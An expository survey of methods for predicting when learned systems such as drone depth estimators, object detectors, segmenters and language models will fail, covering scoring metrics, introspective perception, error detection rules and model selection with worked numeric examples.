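# Predicting when a learned system will fail from signs in its own behaviour

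## What a failure predictor is and how it is scored

A failure predictor is a rule or a second model that estimates how likely a trained system is to be wrong on a particular case. The trained system, called the base system from here on, may be an image classifier, a drone's depth estimator, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools). Its wrong answers take the same form as its right ones and often come with the same apparent confidence, so people who rely on it want a way to tell them apart before acting. Roboticists call this task introspection or safety monitoring, medical imaging researchers call it failure detection, and language model researchers mostly call it uncertainty quantification or hallucination detection.

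A high risk score may reflect something about this system on this attempt, or only that the task is hard and most systems would usually fail at it. Knowing that a task is hard helps in deciding where to spend effort, but it helps much less in deciding whether to trust an answer the system has already given.

### From recorded mistakes to a risk score

Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, write the base system as a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output, and add a second function $g$ that assesses it. A failure predictor is a $g$ that returns a number. Building one usually goes like this:

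1. Collect cases like those the base system will meet in use, and run it on them.
2. Compare each output with the right answer and record a failure label: 1 for wrong, 0 for right.
3. Compute one or more signals for each case, such as the blur in an image or the disagreement among several answers.
4. Fit a model that turns the signals into a risk score. If there is a single signal and it already rises with risk, a threshold on it will do.
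5. Act on the score when a new case arrives.

For language models, there is often no fitting step. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which flags an answer as a hallucination (a plausible statement that is false or unsupported) if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

Labelling failures requires judgement. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network that outputs a steering angle is always slightly off, so someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. With text, someone has to judge meaning so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" get the same label. Ferreira and colleagues argue against labelling a case as bad whenever the input looks unlike the training data, because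 some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still produce errors. A predictor trained on that label learns to detect novelty, and someone still has to check how often novelty and error coincide.

A predictor that scores well can also fail to help if the system has no safe way to respond to its alarms. Robots usually switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component, but systems that steer by vision often don't have one. They can hand control to a human, which is hazardous when the reaction has to be fast, or brake in an emergency stop, which may be unsafe on a highway. A chatbot has less drastic options, such as declining to answer, asking what the user meant, or looking something up. The right alarm threshold depends on how bad a false alarm and a missed failure would each be, and none of the measures below provides that information.

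### Five sources of signal

Signals come from five places, which differ in how much access to the base system they require and in when they become available.

- The input. The predictor needs only the image or the prompt, so its score is ready before the base system runs; Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, used such a score to warn a drone about unreliable camera frames.
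- The output of a single run. The answer itself is visible to anyone, but the probabilities behind it require what Kang and colleagues call gray-box access, and the full signal arrives only once the system has answered.
- Repeated answers. This takes nothing more than permission to ask the same question several times (black-box access), and the signal arrives after the last answer, at several times the cost.
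- Internal activity. Reading the values inside a network takes white-box access, which normally means running the model oneself, but the signal can arrive before any answer does.
- Self-report. A text interface is enough, and a prompt can ask for the model's confidence before or after the answer; *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also counts hedging words as a report of this kind.

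*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a language model's internal activity early in its reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, read the model's state 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) into its reasoning. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe's predictions had an AUROC of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

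A monitor that reads only the input is easy to build separately and attach to any system. But Ferreira and colleagues note that, because it reads only the input, it is poorly suited to predicting errors specific to one network. Internal layers carry more information about the particular network, but researchers have not settled which layer to read or how to read it.

Kang and colleagues also distinguish a score for a question from a score for a question and one answer to it. An input-only score is the same for every answer to a question, and the spread of repeated answers is too if one number describes the whole batch. Such scores can identify questions the system tends to fail, but they cannot separate a good answer from a bad one to the same question. For this reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues,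 2026) reports AUROC within each task as well as pooled over many tasks.

### Two senses of "introspection"

In robotics, introspection means a learned assessment of reliability, whatever input the assessment uses. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes early work that called a perception algorithm introspective if it could predict errors in its own output. In practice, a separate model often makes the prediction. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a line of research that trains a secondary model on raw sensor data, with no information about how the perception algorithm works inside.

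Researchers who study language models want something close to the reverse, access to a model's states that outsiders lack, but they disagree about how much to require. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helps cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person can then report a fever correctly, and the fever helped cause the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than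 any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

One study tested whether language models can judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's text is. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, they almost always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

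*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspective. The description must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must not influence the description through text the model has already written, since an outsider could read that too. The model must also represent the state as a state, rather than merely output its content. Lindsey inserted the activity pattern of a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments of both kinds and describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

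A system can be introspective in either sense without being introspective in the other. A drone's failure predictor that reads only camera frames is introspective by the roboticists' definition but counts as a third party under Song's. A language model that reliably named inserted concepts would satisfy much of Lindsey's definition but might still predict its own arithmetic errors poorly. A failure predictor doesn't need privileged access to be useful. But if a model's stated confidence predicts its errors no better than an outsider's guess from the same question, both are probably tracking the question's difficulty.

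### One error, an average or a choice

Estimating a system's average accuracy is a related problem that uses many of the same signals. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses the internal representations of language models still in training to estimate the share of benchmark questions they would get right, because generating all the answers at every checkpoint takes too much computation. Even a correct estimate of 80% doesn't help identify which 20% of the answers are wrong.

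The other is choosing a model. Wei and colleagues include a version in which $g$ looks at the input and decides whether to run $f$ or an alternative $h$. Knowing the risk of $f$ alone is not enough to make this choice. If both systems would fail on a question, switching wastes money. If $f$ has a 10% chance of failing and $h$ a 1% chance, switching may be worthwhile even though $f$ would probably have been fine. The choice therefore depends on the difference between the two risks, and the two scores must be on the same scale. Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023), in *Diversity Measures*, suggest that the variety in a language model's repeated answers could serve as a feature for predicting failure, as in robotic introspection, and for deciding which model to use, as in meta-learning (learning across many tasks or datasets).

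### Ten cases, scored

Suppose a base system answers ten questions and gets two wrong, and a failure predictor gives each question a risk score between 0 and 1.

| Case | Risk score | Base system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | wrong |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | right |
| E | 0.75 | right |
| F | 0.70 | right |
| G | 0.65 | right |
| H | 0.60 | right |
| I | 0.55 | right |
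| J | 0.50 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Two failures and eight successes make 16 pairs. Failure A scores higher than all eight successes, and failure C scores higher than all of them except B, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

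Precision and recall need a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 flags cases A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures, which is 2/3 here. Recall is the share of failures that are flagged, which is 2/2. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases precision to 1 and reduces recall to 1/2. The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. One common calculation averages the precision at the points where each failure enters the flagged set, which gives (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. On a large dataset, random scores produce an AUPRC near the failure rate instead of near 0.5. AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines a version for each. With successes as the positives, the same ten scores would give an AUPRC of 0.99.

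Accuracy is the share of cases that the predictor labels correctly. Flagging A, B and C is 90% accurate, and flagging nothing is 80% accurate. If we replace each success with ten copies that have the same score, there are 2 failures among 82 cases. The 0.85 threshold still catches both failures but now raises ten false alarms, so precision drops to 17% and accuracy to 88%. Flagging nothing is now 98% accurate, although it catches no failures. AUROC stays at 0.94, while AUPRC falls from 0.83 to 0.58. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data, and they prefer AUPRC to AUROC when the two classes differ greatly in size. Such imbalance is common in practice. In the 48-token experiment above, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so always predicting success would have been 89% accurate.

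None of this depends on whether a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of failure. That depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a classifier for eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease show a diseased retina. The ten scores in the table are badly calibrated. They average 0.725, but the base system failed on 0.2 of the cases, a gap of 0.525.

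The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better. Here it is 0.386. A predictor that gave every case a risk of 0.2 would score much better, at 0.16, and be perfectly calibrated, but it could not rank the cases by risk, so its AUROC would be 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constant predictors in general, and adds that the Brier score rewards both calibration and the separation of easy cases from hard ones.

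Subtracting 0.5 from every score in the table leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. The average risk becomes 0.225, the gap shrinks to 0.025, and the Brier score falls to 0.111, which is now better than the constant predictor's. But an alarm threshold of 0.5 flags nine cases out of ten with the original scores and none with the corrected ones. This example shows why *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats the quality of scores as probabilities separately from how well they rank cases.

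Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall gap, so researchers usually sort cases into bins by score and average the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. This average is called the expected calibration error. In the example, the top five corrected scores have an average risk of 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.4, while the bottom five have an average risk of 0.10 and no failures. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error is 0.075, three times the gap from a single bin. Lin and colleagues caution that the number of bins can change which method looks best. Rudner and Toner note that a model's probabilities are not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data, and give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter.

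If the system may refuse doubtful cases, a risk-coverage curve is a natural way to show the results. Coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and risk is the error rate among those. In the table, the error rate is 20% with no refusals. Keeping the eight lowest-scoring cases gives 80% coverage and one error in eight, or 12.5%, and keeping seven gives 70% coverage and no errors. *ShiftGuard* condenses the curve into one number by accepting cases one at a time from the lowest score upwards and averaging the error rates after each, which gives 0.044 here. Even a perfect ranking would give 0.031, because the base system still got two questions wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns about comparisons between systems for this reason, since an ensemble of networks can have a lower curve than a single network only because it makes fewer mistakes, even when the two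 are equally good at detecting their own mistakes.

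## Training a second model to predict the first one's errors

Daftry and colleagues flew a drone through a forest with one forward-facing camera, estimating the distance to the trees from how the image changed as the drone moved. This method fails under some predictable conditions. An overexposed frame has little detail to match with the next one, and when the drone turns on the spot, near and far trees move across the image together, so the motion carries no information about depth. Daftry and colleagues trained a second network to recognise such moments from the camera images alone, so that the planner would not act on bad depth estimates.

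### A predictor that reads only the camera

To train the network, each frame needed a label that reflected the errors that mattered for flying. During data-collection flights, the drone also carried a stereo pair, two cameras that give depth by comparing two views taken at the same moment. One pipeline planned from single-camera depth and another from stereo depth, and both marked the same candidate paths as clear or likely to end in a collision. A frame's label was the share of paths for which the single-camera pipeline's marking matched the stereo pipeline's, so a depth error that didn't change any path's marking didn't affect the label. Nobody had to annotate images by hand, but any mistakes in the stereo depth carried over into the labels.

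The failure predictor has two streams. One takes a single frame, and the other takes the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel) across several consecutive frames, which reveals fast rotation. Both streams follow the layout of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their outputs are merged into one list of features. A support vector machine computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from a weighted sum of these features. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and made short movements up, down or sideways without rotating, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell. These manoeuvres suited the depth estimator, which was known to need movement without rotation.

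The dataset had 60,000 images from summer and winter flights, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. Daftry and colleagues kept continuous stretches of video together when they split the data. A random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets and made the test too easy.

They compared the predictor with the depth estimator's uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its per-pixel depth estimates. For each score, they discarded the frames rated riskiest and measured the depth error on the rest. The trained predictor did better with three depth estimators: the frame-matching method on the drone, a neural network and a non-linear regression. With the regression, which had a high average error, the variance performed close to chance.

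In flight tests at 1.5 metres per second, the drone with the failure predictor averaged more than 1,000 metres before the pilot had to step in. That was clearly further than an earlier single-camera system flew, and the gap was larger in dense forest. These flights had no stereo depth to check the alarms against, so nobody could count how many were correct. The distance therefore measures the combined effect of the predictor and the emergency manoeuvres. A drone that paused at random to shift sideways might also have flown further than one that never did.

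Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, tried the same idea earlier with simpler tools and got more mixed results. They trained a support vector machine to predict a vision system's accuracy on each image from 14 generic image features, such as colour, texture and line patterns. It did better than chance for image segmentation, estimating a room's vanishing points and predicting how memorable a picture is. When the vision system produced its own confidence score, that score was often a better predictor. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone.

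The two results are compatible because a system's confidence is only as reliable as the model that computes it. If a puddle reflects a tree, a depth estimator may place the reflection at the same wrong distance in every frame, with very little variance. An outside predictor can learn that reflections are risky because its training labels record which outputs were wrong. Most base systems never receive that information in usable form. As Zhang and colleagues point out, training usually rewards a classifier for correct labels, not for lowering its confidence when it is about to fail. The combined score's success suggests that the image features and the system's confidence detect partly different errors.

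An input-only predictor can also miss errors that the input doesn't reveal. The drone's depth estimator carries its depth map forward from frame to frame, so a bad estimate could persist after the image clears, and a predictor that sees only recent frames would have no sign of it. Image networks usually produce the same output for the same input, unlike language models that sample their answers, so a good enough input-only predictor could in principle flag exactly the images that an image classifier gets wrong. In practice, it learns which kinds of image tend to cause errors.

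Zhang and colleagues also measured which penalties for a wrong answer let such warnings improve a system's score. The system earned one point for a correct answer and none for a refusal, and it lost some number of points for a wrong answer. The failure predictor helps only when the penalty is moderate, because the system should always answer if the penalty is tiny and never answer if it is huge. Across six tests, the widest range of penalties in which the predictor helped was 0.14 to 9 points, and the narrowest was 0.41 to 0.67.

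### Locating the error and planning around it

Predicting errors for each part of an image is more useful to a planner than giving the whole frame one score, since a robot can often drive around the area of floor where its vision fails. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, cut each image into overlapping patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained a network to predict one of four outcomes for each patch: the robot's stereo obstacle detector finds a real obstacle, misses one, correctly reports free ground, or reports an obstacle that isn't there. The labels came from a depth camera that was needed only during training, so one robot could carry the extra sensor and a whole fleet could then use the predictor.

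To learn when to distrust the failure predictor itself, they also ran each patch through the network 20 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and used the variance of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Setting aside the most uncertain 30% of the data improved the predictor's accuracy by 6%, to more than 96%. The failures it predicted most confidently fell into two groups, which can help an engineer decide what to fix: reflections and glare, and dark edges at the foot of walls.

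The study also gives evidence on whether an input-only predictor learns about a particular system or only about hard images. Rabiee and Biswas retrained the predictor on the errors of a second stereo algorithm. Both algorithms mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, so a predictor could have anticipated that error by flagging reflections in general. But the first algorithm also failed to detect a blank wall, a weakness of its particular way of matching the two images. The retrained predictor learned the second algorithm's failures from the same kind of pixels. The labels therefore tie a predictor to one system, because it learns from them how that system usually handles patches of a certain appearance.

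*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* used patch-level predictions to choose routes. The robot's map consists of places joined by paths, each with an expected travel time and a probability of failure. After every trip along a path, the robot updates the log odds of failure, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as follows:

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p(f \mid z_t)}{1-p(f \mid z_t)} + \ell_{t-1} - \ell_0$$

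Here $p(f \mid z_t)$ is the failure probability predicted from the images on trip $t$, and $\ell_0$ is the starting log odds of failure. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% chance of failure, so $\ell_0$ is −4.6. If the predictor gives 50% from the first trip's images, the log odds rise to 0, or 50%. If it gives 50% again on the second trip, they rise to 4.6, or 99%. The formula treats each trip as independent evidence, but a predictor that misjudges a shiny floor on one trip will probably misjudge it on the next, so the second increase can be much too large.

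Even so, the image-based planner outperformed one that counted past failures on each path. It completed all 11 tasks in a maze against 8 for the counting planner, all 20 on a large office floor against 16, and 97 of 100 in simulation against 83. The counting planner can avoid a hazard only after failing there, whereas the image-based planner can recognise one on its first visit.

The study also trained a network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images, without first predicting perception errors. This network did about as well in the environment where it had trained, but much worse in a new one. Navigation failures such as collisions are rare and costly, so the network had few examples to learn from and probably learned what the training environment looked like. There are far more examples of perception errors, because a depth camera can label patches in every frame.

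In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) predicted disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car can't continue safely and a human has to take over. Classifiers trained on recorded disengagements were 78.8% accurate with the car's state as input (its speed, steering and acceleration), 79.6% with its planned paths and 85.1% with camera images. Combining all three gave 89.1%. The combined classifier predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15%. But if one driving sequence in a hundred ended in a disengagement, only about one alarm in 18 would be correct.

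### Reading the system's output

A predictor that sees the base system's output can detect errors that the input alone would not reveal. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used an object detector's inconsistencies to look for cars it had missed. Self-driving cars often carry two cameras a short distance apart. If the detector finds a car in the right-hand image, geometry gives the car's position in the left-hand image, and finding nothing there suggests a miss. Video allows a similar check. A tracker follows a car from one frame to the next, and the detector should find it again in the new position.

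A gap can be spurious because something hides the car from one camera, the tracker has drifted, or the first detection was false. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separates real misses from spurious ones. Its inputs describe the position, size and confidence of each candidate miss, and how much other detections overlap it. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the forest on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. With the video check, its average precision was 0.87 to 0.94 across three detectors, compared with 0.65 to 0.87 when every candidate was flagged. The stereo check was less precise, at 0.77 to 0.88.

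This clue comes closer than an image-only score to isolating a failure on one attempt. The two images show the same car at almost the same moment, so they are about equally difficult, yet the detector found it in only one. But a car missed in both images, or never detected in the first place, doesn't become a candidate. The precision figures leave out those cars, which may be the most dangerous ones.

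Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, developed a test that needs only one image and no record of past failures. A face recognition system compares a new photograph with every person in its gallery and returns the person with the highest similarity score. The test compares that score with the next-highest scores rather than with a fixed threshold, because a score that is high for one photograph may be ordinary for another.

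At most one person in the gallery is the right one, so nearly all the scores come from wrong matches. The top score should stand out from the others if it belongs to the right person; otherwise it is just the largest of many wrong-match scores. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, the largest scores approximately follow a Weibull distribution when scores have an upper and a lower limit, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. The test takes the $n$ highest scores, fits a Weibull distribution to all of them except the top one, and predicts success if the top score would be extremely unlikely under that fit. The user has to choose $n$, and the best choice grows with the size of the gallery.

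One experiment used a face recognition algorithm that had identified 935 photographs correctly and 269 incorrectly. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, the test misjudged roughly 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures, while a plain threshold on the top score misjudged about 20% of each. At those rates, the test would catch about 242 failures with 94 false alarms, compared with about 215 failures and 187 false alarms for the plain threshold. Comparing the top score with the runners-up probably removes some of the effect of difficulty, because a bad photograph can lower the runners-up's scores too.

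In image segmentation, a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Its last layer, the softmax, produces a set of class probabilities that add up to 1. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, used those probabilities to predict whether each object in the network's output overlapped at all with a real object of the same class. They calculated two measures of doubt for each pixel:

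$$E = -\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y \qquad\qquad D = 1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}$$

$E$ is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled by the number of classes $q$, and is high when the probability is spread over many classes. $D$ depends only on the two largest probabilities and is high when they are close. Both are 0 when the network gives all the probability to one class and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. Between these extremes, they can rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give $D = 0.90$ and $E = 0.86$, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give $D = 0.75$ and $E = 0.95$.

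A network's uncertainty is often high at the edges of objects, even those it identifies correctly, so averaging over the whole object mixes this ordinary uncertainty with more serious uncertainty. Rottmann and colleagues therefore averaged the edge and the interior separately. They combined 15 such measures, including the object's size, with its average class probabilities in a logistic regression. On 500 street scenes, the better of two networks predicted 45,194 objects, a quarter of which overlapped with nothing real. The regression detected these false objects with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for average entropy alone. At its default threshold, it missed about 40% of them.

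One of the larger improvements came from adding the edge measure and the predicted class to the regression. The class shows which kinds of object the network often gets wrong, but that record is the same for every object with that label. Measures of the network's uncertainty within an object are closer to evidence about that particular prediction.

This predictor scores only objects that the network has produced, so it can't find a pedestrian the network missed. *MetaFusion* (2019) describes a way to recover such objects. The usual rule gives each pixel its most probable class, which favours common classes such as road. *MetaFusion* corrects the probabilities for how common each class is, which produces more objects of the rare classes, many of them false. A classifier that uses measures like $E$ and $D$ then decides which of the extra objects to discard.

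A risk score alone doesn't show how to handle a risky case. If the classes overlap in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), more training data won't separate them, and the system should decline to answer or ask a person. If the case is unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty), collecting similar examples should help. If the base system keeps failing in a region with plenty of clear examples, it may be too simple for the task.

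An ensemble of failure predictors can roughly separate these causes. Engineers can train several predictors on random subsets of the same error labels, calculate the entropy of their average prediction, and subtract the average of their individual entropies. The remainder measures how much the predictors disagree, which indicates epistemic uncertainty. If ten predictors all give a 0.5 chance of an error, the entropy of the average and each individual entropy are both 1 bit, so the remainder is 0 and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If five give 0.1 and five give 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but each individual entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the remainder is 0.53 bits. A confident, unanimous prediction of failure suggests that the base system is too simple.

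Combining these quantities into one risk score takes some care. Adding the error probability to the entropy gives 1.5 for a case with an even chance of error but only 1.0 for a case where an error is certain, so the sum would rank the certain failure as safer.

### Error detection rules

The scores above are hard to explain to the person who has to act on them. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, grouped a vision system's failures by visible attributes and turned the groups into "specification sheets" that lay people could follow. The sheets predicted failures in face and animal recognition better than several baselines did. Error detection rules have a similar purpose and a simple logical form:

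$$\text{error}_A(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_A(x) \wedge \bigl(C_1(x) \vee C_2(x) \vee \dots\bigr)$$

The rule flags an error if the model predicts class $A$ for $x$ and at least one of the conditions $C_1, C_2, \dots$ holds. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review three sources of conditions: expert knowledge of the subject, the outputs of other models, and other outputs of the same model.

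*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) applies such rules to a model that gives each picture of a military vehicle a broad label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". If the model labels a vehicle both "tank" and "2S19", a type of self-propelled artillery, at least one label must be wrong. The learning algorithm was not given a list of which vehicles were tanks, but it recovered most of the hierarchy by finding which combinations of labels occurred with errors.

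The system discards any prediction that a rule flags, so choosing a rule's conditions involves a trade-off between removing errors and keeping correct predictions. Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 real tanks, and the model labels 100 pictures "tank", 80 of them correctly. A rule using condition 1, that the specific label is not a type of tank, would discard 12 wrong predictions and 3 correct ones. A rule using condition 2, that a second model disagrees, would discard 16 wrong predictions and 14 correct ones.

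| Rule | "Tank" predictions kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Condition 1 | 85 | 77 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Condition 2 | 70 | 66 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Shakarian and colleagues describe an earlier learning algorithm that looks for the highest precision within a limit on lost recall. It would choose condition 2 with no limit and condition 1 with a limit of five percentage points. Kricheli and colleagues instead chose the conditions with the best F1 score for finding errors, which combines the precision and recall of the flags themselves. Condition 1 catches 12 of the 20 errors with 15 flags, so its F1 score is 2 × 12 / (15 + 20), or 0.69. Condition 2 scores 2 × 16 / (30 + 20), or 0.64. Their algorithm adds conditions one at a time, each time taking the one that needs the fewest extra flags per extra error caught, and then keeps the best set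 it has found.

Shakarian and colleagues analysed when such rules can help at all. Let $\pi$ be the model's precision for class $A$ and $r$ its recall. Let $q$ be the share of its $A$ predictions for which the condition holds, and $e$ the share of those that are wrong. Their results, in this notation, are:

$$\text{gain in precision} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\bigl(e - (1-\pi)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{loss of recall} = (1-e)\,q\,\frac{r}{\pi}$$

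For condition 1, $q$ is 0.15 and $e$ is 0.8. Precision rises by 0.15/0.85 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.106, and recall falls by 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03, which matches the table. Both formulas hold whether or not the condition and the errors are independent.

A rule therefore raises precision exactly when errors are more common under the condition than among the model's $A$ predictions in general. This requirement is easy to meet. If 21% of the predictions under condition 1 were wrong, instead of 80%, the rule would still meet it, but would raise precision by just 0.2 percentage points and lower recall by 12 points. A rule can't raise recall, because it only removes predictions.

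Rules may also stop working when the data change. Shakarian and colleagues argue that contradictions between labels are safe from this, since a vehicle can't be both a tank and a piece of artillery in any dataset. That is true, but the rule has to reject one of the two labels. If the specific label is usually the wrong one on new pictures, a rule that rejects "tank" will throw away correct predictions.

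Correcting an error is harder than detecting it. Suppose the 15 pictures flagged by condition 1 show three tanks, seven artillery pieces and five other vehicles. Relabelling them all as artillery makes seven correct instead of three. But if the model's artillery predictions are normally 75% correct, adding a batch that is only 47% correct lowers that figure. Shakarian and colleagues prove that moving flagged cases to another class can raise that class's precision only if the new label is correct for them more often than it is for the cases already in the class.

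Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with a neural network that had the same design as the base model but was trained to predict its errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct predictions not flagged. The rules scored 84% and the network 80% on military vehicles, 84% against 73% on 50 classes from ImageNet, and 67% against 65% on 36 classes from OpenImages. The comparison somewhat favours the rules because they could use the outputs of several additional models, while the network was a retrained image classifier. Part of the rules' advantage may therefore come from the extra models rather than from their logical form.

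### Why not fix the base system instead?

If someone can predict a system's errors, it seems they should use that knowledge to remove them. The biometrics researchers Phillips and Beveridge formalized this argument, as Scheirer and colleagues recount. They argued that if a measure of image quality always predicted whether a matching algorithm would succeed, it would be equivalent to a perfect matching algorithm.

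If a yes/no classifier had a predictor that flagged every error and nothing else, reversing the flagged answers would make them all correct. With an imperfect predictor, reversing them can do more harm than good. Suppose the classifier is wrong 5% of the time overall and 30% of the time on flagged cases. The flags are informative because they mark cases with six times the usual risk, but reversing the flagged answers would make 70% of them wrong. The system should instead refuse to answer those cases or have them checked. Even a classifier that nobody could improve would be more likely to err on some cases than others, and a second model could learn to recognise them.

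Knowing that an answer is wrong helps even less when there are many possible answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that in segmentation, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the image. They also note that some base systems, such as their vanishing-point estimator, follow fixed geometric procedures, so there is no training to improve. In other cases, the base system can't easily use the information that reveals the error. The overall appearance of a scene may show that the system is likely to fail on an image, for example, but a system that labels small patches has no obvious way to use that information.

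The objection is stronger when the two models use the same information. In the test on image memorability, the base system already used many of the features that Zhang and colleagues gave their failure predictor, and the predictor helped less there than on other tasks. Kricheli and colleagues also fed their learned rules back into training, penalizing the model whenever its labels violated one. Accuracy on specific vehicle types rose from 54% to 62%, but on the ImageNet classes, where the model was already 85.8% accurate, it rose only to 86.3%.

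Kuhn found a similar contrast with a network trained to repair another network's segmentation errors. It improved performance by 0.7% on ordinary images and by more than 8% on heavily compressed ones. Plausibly, compression introduces regular errors that a second network can learn to undo, while most errors on ordinary images come from real ambiguity. Engineers can both retrain the base system and use a failure predictor, but retraining changes which errors the base system makes, so they must collect new failure labels and train the predictor again.

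Softmax confidence, the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, takes less computation than either method. The 2022 study *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the more elaborate ones consistently beat softmax confidence. The experiments of Daftry and Rottmann favour a trained predictor, but they compared it with depth variance and average entropy, on tasks whose output is a whole map with no single softmax value. Kricheli and colleagues used more recent image networks but left softmax confidence out of their comparison. The case for training a second model is therefore weaker for an ordinary classifier than for a robot's depth estimator, and softmax confidence is the first baseline to compare it with. Researchers have also trained second models to predict language models' errors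 from other inputs, such as the variety of a model's repeated answers or its internal activity.

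## Choosing a model by predicting which one will succeed

In 1976, John Rice described a general version of the choice between systems: picking an algorithm for a problem from the problem's measurable features, without first running every candidate. Cunha, Soares and de Carvalho (2018), in *Algorithm Selection for Collaborative Filtering*, set out his formulation in terms of four spaces. The problem space $P$ contains the problems, such as datasets to classify. The feature space $F$ contains their measurable properties, the algorithm space $A$ contains the candidates, and the performance space $Y$ contains scores such as accuracy. For a problem $x$ with features $f(x)$, the task is to find a selection mapping $S$ that chooses the algorithm with the best performance:

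$$S(f(x)) = \alpha \in A \quad \text{such that } y(\alpha(x)) \text{ is as high as possible}$$

The mapping uses only the features, so it must choose the same algorithm for two problems with identical features, even if different algorithms would suit them. Failure predictors that use only the input have the same limitation.

### Learning from past datasets

Rice's formulation leaves open how to find the mapping. Meta-learning treats this as supervised learning, with each past dataset as one training example. Engineers run every candidate algorithm on every past dataset and record the results. They also measure properties of each dataset, called meta-features, and train a model to predict the results from them. For example, *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues, 2026) predicted the accuracy of each candidate classifier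 on a new image dataset and chose the one with the highest predicted accuracy. Across 56 datasets, the predicted rankings of the classifiers were more than 86% accurate on average.

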